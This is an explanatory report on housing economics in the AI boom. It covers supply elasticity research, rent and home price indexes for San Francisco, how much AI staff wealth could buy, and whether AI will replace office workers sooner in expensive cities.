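Sumner is right that the city with less building attracts fewer people and so has less total income. But the last row still shows a large difference in the ratio that Louie and colleagues compare across cities. They found almost the same ratio in both halves, and got the same results when they used income per person or population growth alone, demand linked to climate and industry mix, or demand from remote workers after 2019. This objection therefore seems weaker than it first appears.

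Uneven gains in construction productivity could still hide real differences in elasticity. Suppose construction became more productive in San Francisco as incomes there grew, but not in Austin, where incomes also grew quickly. San Francisco could then add as many homes as a city with looser rules. Louie and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the productivity gains would have to offset the tighter limits almost exactly for decades. Even if it did happen, they add, supply constraints would still not explain the differences in prices.

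Furth also points to the number *c* in the equation. With Saiz's measure, prices rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year less in the easier half than in the harder half at the same income growth, or about 19 percent over 20 years. Furth sees this as a sign that supply limits raised prices. Louie and colleagues' reply is less conclusive on this point. They answer that the number of homes did not differ in the same way. If Saiz's elasticities were correct, the harder half must also have had bad luck that reduced its housing stock by about 1 percent a year, and the easier half must have had good luck of a similar size. They find this implausible because the average American metro area's housing stock grew by only about 1 percent a year in total.

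Their own explanation is that price indexes cannot fully adjust for quality, including the quality of a location. Oceans and mountains limit building and also attract rich people. If the rich become richer, they bid up prices in these places without needing more homes. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

Furth would also restrict the comparison to the largest and most constrained cities. Louie and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided metro areas into four groups instead of two, or grouped them by population. They warn against comparing only a few superstar cities, because those cities also have industries that other cities lack. Some doubt remains about the Bay Area, which matters most for AI, because an average over hundreds of metro areas could miss something unusual about one of them.

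Cities may also have become more alike in how readily they build housing. Glaeser and Gyourko (2025) argue that regulation has tightened in all metro areas. Miami, Tampa and Phoenix ranked first, fifth and ninth for price growth among 20 large American metro areas between 2000 and 2024. If the Sunbelt no longer builds as readily, older measures would overstate the differences between cities. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Louie and colleagues find the same pattern between 1980 and 2000.

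In August 2026 the same group, with Rami Najjar, questioned whether a city has a single supply elasticity. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) describes a city where everyone wins a lottery and nobody moves. People spend some of the money on better housing, so prices rise while the number of homes stays the same, and supply looks completely inelastic. If poor migrants arrive instead, builders add cheap homes, prices barely change, and supply looks very elastic, even though the rules and the land are the same. The paper suggests that the growth in Bay Area tech incomes may resemble the lottery.

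An AI boom that makes a fairly small number of people rich could therefore raise prices a lot and add few homes. In their model, if only the rich win the lottery, higher prices can drive out so many poorer households that the population falls. Their earlier estimate of a supply elasticity of about 1 also reflects the mix of people whose demand grew between 2000 and 2020, which may be different in an AI boom.

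### What the finding does not mean

Murray and Helm observed that people mostly read the first study as support for what they already believed. Louie and colleagues expect prices to fall if more homes appear for a reason unrelated to demand, and they see no conflict between their findings and evidence that new buildings reduce rents. In 11 major American cities, for example, new buildings lowered nearby rents by 5 to 7 percent relative to trend. They also accept that regulation can affect prices in a neighborhood, though the effect on the whole metro area is weaker because people and builders go elsewhere.

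They conclude, more narrowly, that existing measures of regulation and geography do not predict which metro areas will respond to growing demand with more homes and lower prices. They accept that the measures may be poor, in which case economists know little about how to make supply more elastic. Louie and colleagues conclude in the abstract of a February 2026 revision that relaxing regulation "may not affect housing affordability".

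Howard and Liebersohn, who reached a similar result, are more cautious about policy. They found in 2021 that the effect of income growth on rents did not depend on measured supply elasticity, which they attribute to people moving easily between cities. They have since written that nobody should interpret their paper as a case against deregulation.

### Evidence from changes in the rules

Zoning changes are a more direct test because researchers can compare the same city before and after. Louie and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Yonah Freemark, which found that the effects of these changes on prices and construction were mixed and generally modest.

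In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, an unusually broad change. *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland* (Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips, 2023) compared rezoned areas with areas where the rules did not change. Construction rose strongly in the rezoned areas, and the increase was too large to come only from developers moving projects from elsewhere in the city. In separate work, Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years after the change, rents for three-bedroom homes were roughly a quarter to a third lower than they would have been without it. The rent estimate comes from comparing Auckland with a weighted average of other places in New Zealand, all of them smaller, so it is less certain than the rise in construction.

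California's SB 79, signed in October 2025, allows apartment buildings of up to nine stories near major transit stops in the state's most urban counties, even where local zoning forbids them. Most of it took effect in July 2026, and cities can postpone it on some sites. Apartment buildings take years to plan and build, so by December 2026 the law may have affected applications and land prices, but it can hardly have changed the number of homes.

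Land prices near the stops could rise at first even if the law eventually lowers rents. A site that can hold 40 homes is worth more than one that can hold four, as long as rents do not fall much. Landowners collect most of the gain if a city rezones only a few sites, but more of it goes to tenants if the city rezones most of its land, as Auckland did, because owners then have to compete for builders.

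### If AI makes construction cheaper

AI could reduce the cost of designing buildings, and robots could do some of the work on site. *Frequently Asked Questions* cites a new, much cheaper construction technique as an example of a change that should lower prices. Whether tenants benefit depends on whether builders can use the technique to add homes.

In the two cities from the start, the building costs $20,000 a year per home, and land rent is $34,000 in City A and $4,000 in City B. Suppose AI and robots cut the cost of the building by a quarter, to $15,000. City B allows construction and has plenty of land, while City A caps the number of homes.

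| | City A before | City A after | City B before | City B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $20,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Land rent | $34,000 | $39,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Housing rent | $54,000 | $54,000 | $24,000 | $19,000 |

In City B, competition among builders lowers rent by 21 percent, to $19,000. In City A, the same number of people compete for the same number of homes, so rent does not change and the saving becomes land rent. At the earlier discount rate of 6 percent and rent growth of 2 percent, the value of a site in City A rises from $850,000 to $975,000. The owner of an empty lot with permission to build gains the full $125,000. The owner of an existing house gains much less, because the house sells for the same price as before and only the split between building and land changes.

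The table for City A assumes that nobody leaves. But City B is now $5,000 a year cheaper, and some workers in City A will move there. If workers move freely, they keep leaving until rent in City A has also fallen by $5,000, to $49,000, and land rent is back at $34,000. If people are attached to City A, the result lies between these two cases. City A's tenants can therefore gain from cheaper construction even if nobody builds new homes there, as long as other cities do.

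## Has the AI boom raised rents in San Francisco?

San Francisco is the best place to look for an effect of AI on rents, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there and builders add few homes. By the most quoted measure, asking rents in the city rose by about a quarter in the year to November 2026, while national rents barely moved. Hiring and wealth from AI probably explain much of the difference. But the city's rents also fell sharply during the pandemic, so part of the rise is a return to their earlier level.

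### Where the headline figures come from

San Francisco's reported yearly rent growth rose from 13 percent in August 2025 to 22 percent in May 2026 and 26 percent in October. These figures appeared, respectively, in Axios' *AI hiring spree pushes San Francisco rents to pre-pandemic levels*, Maglione's *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026), and La Vie Zine's *San Francisco rents soar 26% to record heights* (2026). All three come from the same series by Zumper, an apartment listing site, and refer to the median asking rent of a one-bedroom apartment within the city limits.

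Other reports cover the months between. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) gives a figure from before the pandemic, and The Real Deal (2025) gives one for September 2025. For 2026, Zumper's *National Rent Report* covers April, and CRE Daily's *San Francisco Rents Surge as National Averages Stabilize* (2026) covers June. *加州4城市躋身全美十大租金最高城市* (Wang, 2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, covers November 2026.

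| Month | One-bedroom | Change in a year | Two-bedroom | Change in a year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | $3,560 | | | | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| August 2025 | $3,415 | +13.3% | $4,780 | +16.3% | Axios |
| September 2025 | $3,520 | +10.7% | $5,000 | +17.1% | The Real Deal |
| April 2026 | $3,850 | +19.9% | $5,340 | +22.8% | Zumper |
| May 2026 | about $4,000 | +22% | $5,500 | | Maglione |
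| June 2026 | over $4,000 | +21.9% | over $5,700 | | CRE Daily |
| September 2026 | $4,400 | +25.4% | $6,340 | | La Vie Zine |
| October 2026 | $4,430 | +26.2% | $6,320 | +27.9% | La Vie Zine |
| November 2026 | $4,410 | +26% | $6,620 | +28% | Wang |

SFist (2026) reported a rise of only 14.9 percent from Zumper's May survey. That rise would imply a one-bedroom rent of about $3,480 in May 2025, which does not fit the lower rent of $3,415 that Zumper reported three months later in a rising market. A rise of 22 percent is more plausible because it implies a May 2025 rent of about $3,280.

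The series is also noisy from month to month. Between October and November 2026, the two-bedroom median rose by almost 5 percent while the one-bedroom median fell by 0.5 percent, and it is hard to see why actual rents would have moved so differently.

### Why other indexes show smaller rises

Zumper reports the median asking rent for apartments listed in a given month. That median can change with the mix of apartments, even if no landlord changes a rent. Suppose five apartments are listed at $3,000, $3,300, $3,500, $4,000 and $4,500. If the two cheapest find tenants within hours and drop out of the count, the median rises from $3,500 to $4,000, or 14 percent. According to SFist, Zumper's data also come mainly from newer and larger buildings.

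Apartment List, another listing site, accounts for the mix of apartments by following the same ones from one lease to the next. It starts with the Census Bureau's median rent and updates it using rent growth in those apartments. Apartment List's *San Francisco Rent Report* (2026) puts rent growth in the city at 16.9 percent in the year to May 2026, compared with Zumper's figure of 22 percent.

| Index | What it measures | Area | Year to | Change |
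|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zumper | Median asking rent, one-bedroom | City | November 2026 | +26% |
| Apartment List | Median rent, same apartments over time | City | May 2026 | +16.9% |
| Apartment List | The same | Metro area | May 2026 | +6.3% |
| Zillow | Typical rent | Metro area | September 2026 | +11.8% |
| CoStar | Average apartment rent | San Francisco market, without San Jose and the East Bay | November 2026 | +12.9% |

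The Zillow figure is from Ng (2026), *Housing demand finds a new home in rentals, up 19.2%*, and the CoStar figure is from CoStar Group's *Apartments.com Releases Multifamily Rent Growth Report for November 2026* (2026). Even similar measures can differ. Rents rose 6.1 percent in 2025 according to CoStar's *San Francisco multifamily rent growth resumed positive trajectory in December* (2026), but 1.9 percent according to Yardi Matrix's *San Francisco Multifamily Market Report* (2026). Yardi Matrix probably covers a wider area or older buildings, because its average rent of $2,885 is far below the others.

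Rents rose by roughly 15 to 25 percent in a year in San Francisco, and by about half that in the wider area. The increase fades quickly with distance from the city. In Hayward, across the bay, rents fell by 1.7 percent in the year to May 2026, according to Apartment List. This pattern is consistent with new demand coming from people who want to live near offices in the city. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Apartment Rents Surge Past Pre-Pandemic Highs* locates the strongest demand around Mission Bay and SoMa, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices.

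All of these figures describe rents for people who are moving. Tenants who stay usually face smaller increases, and many live under rent control. A software engineer in San Mateo County, just south of the city, told Hong (2026, *The AI boom made San Francisco so crowded*) that his rent rose 9.9 percent when he renewed his lease. The average rent that San Franciscans pay has therefore risen by much less than 26 percent, and it will keep rising as leases turn over, even if asking rents stop rising.

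### Expensive homes and cheap ones

Home prices began to climb steeply later than rents did. The median sale price in the San Francisco metro area reached a record $1.7 million in March 2026, according to the brokerage Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* (2026). That was 14.4 percent more than a year before, the largest yearly rise in eight years. In the city itself, the median price of a house had reached $2.15 million by the end of May, according to Maglione. Hong reported that the brokerage Compass found a 17 percent rise for single-family homes in August, and Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* gives Compass's September figure for all homes in the city as 25 percent. These are medians too, so they can rise because more mansions sell, even if no house gains value.

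Redfin's report avoids part of this problem by comparing neighborhoods. It sorts Bay Area ZIP codes into five groups by price and follows the median sale price in each, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. From 2020 to 2022, prices rose by close to 20 percent in all five groups, mostly because mortgage rates were at record lows. From 2023 to 2025, prices rose by 13.4 percent in the most expensive group and 6.3 percent in the next group down, but fell by 3.8 percent in the cheapest, according to *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* (Angelo, 2026). Prices ranged from $3.1 million to $7.6 million in the top group and from $535,000 to $615,000 in the bottom group.

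Even without AI, higher interest rates could produce a gap like this, because rich buyers often pay cash and others need a mortgage, but rates rose everywhere and Redfin found no similar gap in other expensive coastal cities. In New York the most expensive ZIP codes had the slowest growth. In Los Angeles they did only slightly better than the rest, and in Seattle they grew about as fast as two of the cheaper groups. Seattle is a useful comparison because Microsoft and Amazon staff there also own shares that rose with AI. The Bay Area's gap therefore seems to have a more local cause than a rise in technology shares.

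Redfin says the analysis is not causal, and cheap homes did badly for at least one other reason. Its chief economist, Daryl Fairweather, told Angelo that many are condos with high monthly fees or houses that need major repairs. That can explain why their prices fell, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two most expensive groups.

The pattern fits Louie and colleagues' August 2026 lottery model, in which a few people become much richer. It also suggests that most Bay Area homeowners had gained little from AI by the end of 2025, though they may have gained more in 2026.

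### How much could AI staff buy?

Most AI staff have not yet sold their shares. Redfin's *OpenAI, Anthropic Employees Could Buy Nearly One-Third of All Homes* (July 2026) estimates that if both companies went public, their current and former staff would hold $198 billion after tax, equal to 29 percent of the total value of homes in the San Francisco metro area.

For OpenAI, Redfin counts $80 billion in vested shares, which staff already own outright, and $50 billion that the company has set aside for future grants. It treats the two together as 26 percent of the company, or $260 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion, and assumes that $135 billion is left after tax. Anthropic does not publish its staff's share of the company, so Redfin assumes 10 to 15 percent, as at similar companies. At a valuation of $965 billion, the midpoint is about $120 billion, or $63 billion after tax. Redfin then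 divides the total by $692 billion, its estimate of what the area's homes were worth at the end of 2024.

The result depends a good deal on these choices. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Staff wealth as a share of home values |
|---|---|
| Redfin's estimate | 29% |
| Without OpenAI's $50 billion for future grants | 21% |
| Home values 14.4% higher, in line with the rise to March 2026 | 25% |
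| Anthropic valued at $2 trillion | 38% |
| Including homes in the San Jose and Oakland areas | 8% |

La Vie Zine reported in October that Anthropic had filed for a listing that could value it at up to $2 trillion, so Redfin's total may now be too low. But the last row matters most, because Redfin's San Francisco area leaves out San Jose and Oakland, where homes are worth another $1.77 trillion and where staff can also live.

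Redfin calls the comparison hypothetical, and nobody expects staff to put all their wealth into houses. But a tenth of the $198 billion would buy about 11,500 homes at $1.72 million each, the median price that Hong gives for June 2026. The city added 2,669 homes in 2025. Prices depend on the small share of homes for sale in a given year, so even a few thousand buyers with cash could move them. Sellers who then use the money to buy another home nearby push up prices there, while those who leave take the gain with them.

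Employees with unsold shares can afford much less housing than their wealth on paper suggests. Fortune (2026) quotes a home seller who described an Anthropic employee with a $300,000 salary and $50 million or $100 million on paper who cannot buy a house in San Francisco. Some sellers have offered to take shares as payment, but both companies must approve any transfer. After a stock market listing, a lockup may also prevent staff from selling their shares for up to 180 days.

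People whose wealth is locked up often rent. Real estate agents told Maglione that would-be buyers were renting apartments while they looked for a house, which pushes up rents, and that one client who was "basically a billionaire" preferred renting. Locked-up wealth can therefore raise rents before it raises home prices.

### Do share sales reach nearby homes?

More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees had sold nearly $7 billion of shares by the end of 2025, an average of roughly $11 million each before tax, according to ARY News' *AI gold rush upends San Francisco housing market*. A broker quoted there said agents noticed a surge in activity in the fall and winter of 2025, around the time these sales became possible. The president of another brokerage told Maglione that the boom started in September and October.

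The timing suggests a link with home prices, but it can't explain how the rise in rents began, since Zumper's one-bedroom rent was already up 13.3 percent in August 2025. Several hundred people with a few million dollars each are enough to start bidding wars over the best houses in San Francisco, where 44 homes sold for at least $1 million over the asking price in June 2026, according to Michigan Public. But they are too few to move the price of an ordinary apartment in Oakland.

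Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that San Francisco home prices surged around the time Facebook listed its shares in 2012 and Uber and Lyft listed theirs in 2019. This is weak evidence that listings raise housing costs, because companies tend to list when their whole industry is doing well and hiring. The rent figures don't support an effect in 2019. Zumper's one-bedroom rent was $3,560 in December 2018, before Uber and Lyft listed, and Axios and The Real Deal give a pre-pandemic figure of $3,500. Home prices may have followed a different pattern, since newly wealthy people are more likely to buy than to rent.

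Separating the effect of a company's stock market listing from the wider boom requires comparing prices of homes near its offices with prices of similar homes farther away, at each step of the listing. If buyers and sellers act on what they expect, prices near the offices should rise when the company files its papers, because expected demand is capitalized into prices. If staff need cash before they can buy, prices should rise when the lockup ends and they can sell their shares. The surge in the fall of 2025 looks more like the second case, since OpenAI's valuation had been rising for years before its staff could sell on this scale. But this is only one episode, and most accounts of it come from people who sell houses.

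Redfin's ZIP code data roughly show how far the wealth had spread by the end of 2025. Prices in the second most expensive group of ZIP codes rose less than half as fast as in the most expensive group, and prices in the cheapest group did not rise. In September 2026 the sharpest increases were still in a few upscale neighborhoods, according to Michigan Public. Mike Simonsen, the chief economist of Compass, expects them to spread as people who lose out there look elsewhere, as happened in earlier booms.

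### The pandemic slump and the return to the office

San Francisco's rents fell sharply in 2020. According to Bisnow's *While U.S. Apartment Rents Stall, San Francisco Market Accelerates*, the average rent was about $2,800 that year, when fewer than three quarters of apartments were occupied, and $3,429 in June 2026. Even at the start of 2024, rents were falling and vacancy was high, according to CoStar.

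The recent rise in San Francisco rents could all be recovery, because relative to other cities they have returned to their pre-pandemic level but not exceeded it. In December 2018, the median one-bedroom in San Francisco cost 2.9 times the median across the 100 cities that Zumper follows, which was $1,212. The ratio was only 2.3 in October 2025, based on Zumper's reported growth rates, and was back to 2.9 in October 2026, when the national median was $1,519. If San Francisco rents keep growing much faster than the national median in 2027, recovery could no longer explain the growth.

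AI could still be the cause, because something had to bring the demand back. Employers have also been calling staff back to the office, and a broker interviewed by Axios credits the mayor's efforts to revive the city. But companies in other cities have called staff back too. In the year to April 2026, Zumper's one-bedroom rent rose by 19.9 percent in San Francisco, 4.9 percent in Boston and 3.7 percent in Seattle, and fell by 2.2 percent in New York and 3.9 percent in Los Angeles. San Francisco had further to recover than most cities, which could account for some of the gap. But a recovery that began only in 2025 and then took a single year seems to need a local cause as well, and AI is the obvious candidate. OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased about 1 million square feet of offices in the city in two years, Hong reports, and more than 40 percent of the country's open AI jobs are there.

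The boom has affected offices and homes very differently. San Francisco's office vacancy rate was still 34.4 percent at the end of 2025, so AI companies could expand into vacant space. But their staff were looking for homes in a market with a vacancy rate under 4 percent.

### How much is due to the shortage of homes?

San Francisco builds very little housing. It added 2,669 homes in 2025, 26 percent below its ten-year average of 3,622, according to La Vie Zine. CRE Daily's *San Francisco Multifamily Rents Surge 8.4% as US Stalls* (2026) counted only 300 market-rate apartments under construction in mid-2026. In December 2025 the city adopted a plan that allows denser building in more neighborhoods, but homes built under it are years away.

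Rents in Los Angeles fell by 1.8 percent in the year to January 2026, according to The Real Deal (2026), while Apartment List showed San Francisco rents up 13 percent. San Francisco's construction pipeline had been shrinking since 2018, while builders completed about 15,000 apartments in the Los Angeles area in 2025. Los Angeles County also lost 28,000 residents that year, according to Zumper, so supply was not the only difference.

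The Zillow data allow a better comparison because they include cities where demand also grew quickly. Zillow's rental demand index rose strongly in the five metro areas below in the year to September 2026.

| Metro area | Rental demand | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| San Jose | +82.5% | +8.3% |
| San Francisco | +66.9% | +11.8% |
| Austin | +49.3% | +0.7% |
| Miami | +48.9% | +1.8% |
| Phoenix | +43.0% | +1.0% |

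Ng attributes the low rent growth in Austin, Miami and Phoenix to new construction. This is consistent with Louie and colleagues' finding that measures of geography and regulation do not predict price growth over 20 years. A city that has just finished thousands of apartments can absorb a year of strong demand, whatever its building rules.

But a housing shortage alone cannot explain a sudden jump in rents. Over a single year the supply elasticity is close to zero, so with a demand elasticity of 0.7, the formula from the previous section implies that demand must grow by about 9 percent to produce CoStar's 12.9 percent rise. If the city had built at its ten-year average in 2025, it would have had about 950 more homes. That is 0.24 percent of its roughly 400,000 homes, enough to lower rents by about 0.3 percent. The slow construction of 2025 therefore explains almost none of the rise, but decades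 of slow construction mattered because they left the city without enough empty apartments to absorb new demand.

The demand did not come from a large number of new workers either. The metro area, which has more than 2 million jobs, added only about 10,000 to 15,000 in the year to spring 2026, according to Maglione. Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, calls it a mystery that there can be "such a hot housing market when you have such a cold labor market." He suggests that some people are moving in while nobody moves out and nobody builds. Higher spending per person must also contribute. A newcomer with a large AI salary may take a two-bedroom apartment alone where two roommates lived before, and people who cannot afford a mortgage at current rates compete for rentals.

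The city is now debating this question. *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that some people think a lack of housing doesn't fully explain rising rents and evictions. Going by the numbers above, they are right about the cause of the jump. But building could still help, since the same 9 percent growth in demand would have raised rents much less in a city with several thousand empty apartments.

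### Vacancy, evictions and who leaves

CoStar's *San Francisco apartment rents surge into summer* (2026) puts the city's vacancy rate at 3.8 percent in July 2026, and Hong cites 3.7 percent from another firm. Apartment List's *National Rent Report* puts the national rate at 6.9 percent in November. A Mission District resident who has tracked Craigslist listings there since 2021 told Mission Local that the number of listings began to drop sharply in early 2024, well before the largest rent increases.

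Listings can fall because more people are arriving or because fewer are leaving, and there are signs that fewer are leaving. The head of leasing at a local apartment agency told Michigan Public that teachers, service workers and families become "financially trapped in place", because a move within the city would mean paying the new rents. Their apartments never reach the market, and newcomers bid for what remains. In Moretti's model, residents who get no raise leave the booming city. So far many of them seem to be keeping their old leases instead, which protects them but makes the shortage worse for anyone who has to move.

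Landlords now have more to gain from a vacancy. If a tenant pays $3,000 for an apartment that would have rented for $3,500 in November 2025, the owner was giving up $6,000 a year. At a market rent of $4,410, the owner gives up almost $17,000. Eviction notices rose 44 percent from the year before, according to San Francisco Rent Board figures in Main Street Independent's *San Francisco eviction notices rise 44% as AI boom reshapes rents* (2026). The growing gap between old and new rents is a likely reason, but landlords also send notices for unpaid rent and other causes, and not every tenant who gets one has to leave.

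Evidence on who has left is still mostly anecdotal. Mission Local interviewed a woman from Houston who took a job at the city's baseball stadium but ended up renting in Daly City, a 15-minute drive away. Michigan Public spoke to a healthcare worker who found an apartment but doubts he can afford to stay. Such stories are better evidence about people who fail to get in than about residents who move out, and the number of departures won't be clear until migration data for 2026 are available.

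### Has the fall in AI shares reached housing?

AI-related shares have dropped sharply since October 2026, but rents showed no clear reaction in November. CoStar Group put yearly rent growth in San Francisco at 12.9 percent, up from 11 percent in July. Zumper's one-bedroom rent fell 0.5 percent from its October record, but November is usually the slowest month for rentals. Apartment List's national median rent fell 0.6 percent that month.

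Rents and sale prices would probably take longer than a month to react to a fall in share prices. Rents depend mainly on salaries and hiring, which companies do not cut as soon as their shares fall. Buyers and sellers agree on prices weeks before a sale closes, so the November sales partly reflect October's share prices. Much of the AI wealth in San Francisco has also not been spent yet. Anthropic filed for its listing on October 26, so a full 180-day lockup would run into the spring of 2027 even if the listing were quick. A lasting fall in share prices would reduce what staff can spend when the lockup ends, and the first sign would most likely be fewer offers on the most expensive houses.

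## Will AI replace workers first in expensive cities?

San Francisco's rents rose partly because AI companies and their staff compete for space there. Other expensive cities have far fewer AI companies, but they have many office workers whose tasks AI can do. Employers in those cities pay more for the same work, so they save more when software replaces someone. Earlier office software eliminated routine jobs faster in expensive cities, partly for this reason. By late 2026 jobs were growing slowly or disappearing in several of the American places most exposed to AI, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

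### Why housing costs affect automation

Software costs about the same in New York as in Toledo, but a New York employer has to pay staff enough to live nearby. In *IT and Urban Polarization* (2021), Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro argue that firms in expensive cities therefore have the most to gain from replacing staff with information technology (IT). Their paper appeared in a journal in January 2026, and the American Economic Association's summary, *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (2026), gives the final estimates.

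In the two-city example, employers pay $120,000 in City A and $90,000 in City B for the same job. Suppose an AI system can do the whole job for $100,000 a year. A firm in City A would save $20,000 by replacing the worker, while a firm in City B would lose $10,000. Once the system costs less than $90,000, firms in both cities save money by replacing the worker.

City A's workers are therefore at risk earlier, but how much earlier depends on how fast the price falls. IT prices fell by 65 percent between 1990 and 2015, or about 4 percent a year. At that pace, a drop from $120,000 to $90,000 takes about seven years. If the price halves every year, the same drop takes five months, so housing costs may matter less for the timing of AI than they did for earlier software.

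Software usually takes over only part of a job, so firms change their mix of IT and staff. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a firm's ratio of IT to workers rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of IT:

IT per worker = constant × (wage / price of IT)^elasticity.

As IT gets cheaper, firms spend a growing share of their budget on it if the elasticity of substitution between IT and staff is above 1, and a growing share on staff if it is below 1. The estimated elasticity is 2.5 for routine office workers, such as bookkeepers and data entry clerks, and 0.87 for workers such as scientists and engineers. Since wages are a third higher in City A than in City B, a firm in City A would use about twice as much IT per bookkeeper as one in City B, but only 28 percent more per engineer.

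The next table applies the 65 percent fall in IT prices to both cities. It assumes that wages do not change and that IT starts out as a tenth of the cost of both kinds of work in City B.

| Change in workers needed for the same output | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | −52% | −42% |
| Science and engineering | −8% | −8% |

When a kind of work becomes cheaper, firms also do more of it. Science and engineering output would have to grow by only 9 percent to keep the same number of people employed, while routine office output in City A would have to more than double.

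This result assumes that a city's productivity advantage applies equally to people and software. Firms in City A can afford higher wages because they produce more there. If they produced more only because staff learn from colleagues nearby, a worker who costs a third more might also produce a third more, and the firm would have no extra reason to replace them. The argument is therefore more convincing for a bookkeeper, who probably does about the same work in any city, than for a lawyer who needs to be near clients.

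### What happened with earlier office software

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the idea with data on IT spending at over 200,000 American business sites in 2015. They compared metro areas by their 1980 rents, which later IT spending could not have affected. In the 2021 draft, metro areas with rents one standard deviation (21.4 percent) higher had IT budgets 3.7 percent higher per worker, or about $107 a year. The difference was 2.2 percent between sites of the same company, so the gap is not only due to heavy IT spenders having offices in expensive cities.

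Between 1990 and 2015, the share of workers in routine office jobs fell by 0.8 percentage points more in metro areas where rents were one standard deviation higher. The decline was about 4.5 points larger in the most expensive metro areas than in the cheapest, which is a large difference because these jobs made up only 23 percent of employment in the average metro area in 2015. In 1990 the share of routine office jobs was higher in expensive cities than in cheap ones, but by 2015 it was lower. The average real wage of the remaining routine workers also fell, by 2.6 percent in the typical metro area and by 5.1 percent where rents were one standard deviation above average.

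To estimate how much of this was due to IT, Eeckhout and colleagues simulated an economy in which IT prices had stayed at their 1990 level. They found that the fall in prices explains about 30 percent of the decline in routine office jobs in expensive cities relative to cheap ones, so most of the decline has other causes. For example, a bank that moves its bookkeeping from Manhattan to a cheaper city produces the same pattern without technology replacing anyone. The draft controls for how easily firms could move a metro area's jobs abroad, which makes little difference, but this doesn't measure how many jobs firms actually moved.

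AEA quotes Hedtrich's view that the effects of AI "should be particularly pronounced in expensive cities." But AI may affect different workers than IT did. IT replaced bookkeepers and made engineers more useful, so expensive cities lost one kind of job while gaining better-paid ones, and their rents kept rising. AI can also write code, draft contracts and analyze data. If firms can substitute it for engineers as easily as they substituted IT for bookkeepers, expensive cities could lose the jobs that have supported their rents since 1990. The estimate of 0.87 comes from data that end in 2015, so it can't settle whether that will happen.

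### Maps of AI exposure

Researchers have estimated which places have the most jobs that AI could change or eliminate. Their results can look contradictory, mainly because they count different things.

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* combines OpenAI's ratings of how much GPT-4 could affect each occupation's work with the number of people in each occupation in each place. It estimates that 43 percent of workers in San Jose and 31 percent in Las Vegas could see at least half of their tasks change, whether AI helps them or replaces them. This is close to the reverse of earlier automation, which mostly affected small towns and factory regions. But the average difference is small, with 35 percent of workers exposed in metro areas and 30 percent elsewhere.

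*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, goes further and estimates job losses. It puts 9.3 million American jobs, about 6 percent of the total, at risk over the next two to five years, with a range of 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI. The share is 9.9 percent in San Jose, the highest of any metro area, and 11.3 percent in the District of Columbia, according to The Fletcher School's *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*. Digital Planet left out new jobs because it thinks there is too little evidence to estimate them. The 9.3 million is therefore an estimate of gross losses, and the net effect on national employment could be much smaller. The range is also wide, so the ranking of cities is more useful than the totals.

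In April 2026, London's city government published a similar study, *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026). It uses ratings from the International Labour Organization, based on what AI could do in early 2025. At least 46 percent of London's workers are in occupations where AI could automate some tasks, compared with 38 percent in the whole UK. Only 6 percent of London's workers, or 313,000 people, are at the highest of the four exposure levels, where AI could automate most tasks, and nearly 90 percent of them do administrative work. Another 14 percent are at the next level, which includes accountants, economists and software developers. The lowest level includes sales assistants and laboratory technicians, most of whose work AI can't do. Dwan-O'Reilly stresses that these figures are not forecasts of job losses.

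The ranking of places can even reverse if it also accounts for how easily people could find other work. KIRO 7's *Nearly 73,000 Seattle jobs highly vulnerable to AI, new study finds* reports on research from the National Bureau of Economic Research and Brookings that counts only jobs that AI is likely to disrupt and whose holders would struggle to find comparable work. By that measure, Seattle and San Francisco are slightly safer than the country as a whole.

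| Source | What it counts | Exposed city | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Workers who could see half or more of their tasks change | San Jose, 43% | Las Vegas, 31% |
| Digital Planet | Jobs that could disappear in 2 to 5 years, ignoring new jobs | San Jose, 9.9% | US, about 6% |
| Dwan-O'Reilly | Workers in occupations where AI could automate some tasks | London, 46% | UK, 38% |
| KIRO 7 | Jobs at risk whose holders would struggle to find similar work | San Francisco, 3.45%; Seattle, 3.1% | US, 3.9% |

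The maps rate each occupation once and apply that rating everywhere, so they can't test the mechanism in Eeckhout and colleagues' paper. A paralegal gets the same rating in San Jose as in Las Vegas. Expensive cities rank high because of the kinds of jobs they have. If employers there also replace a given kind of worker sooner, the maps understate the difference between cities.

In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million online job postings from 2018 to 2024 to measure each neighborhood's exposure to generative AI in 2018 and track the wages employers there advertised. Exposure is highest in the central business and technology districts. They estimated that one standard deviation more exposure lowered a neighborhood's advertised wages by about 17.5 percent in 2023, the first year after OpenAI released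 ChatGPT. The estimated effect shrank to about 10 percent in 2024 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The more exposed neighborhoods kept attracting educated workers, which may have held down pay.

AI may not have caused all of this. Wages in the most exposed neighborhoods peaked in 2021, when the Chinese government was tightening antitrust rules for technology companies, and began to fall before ChatGPT existed. He and colleagues control for those rules, the pandemic and the property slump, and their estimate does not shrink. But they have only a few years of data from before the change, and a second method, which predicts exposure from national job growth, fails their check that neighborhoods were on similar paths beforehand. Job postings also show only what employers offer new staff, and existing staff may have done better.

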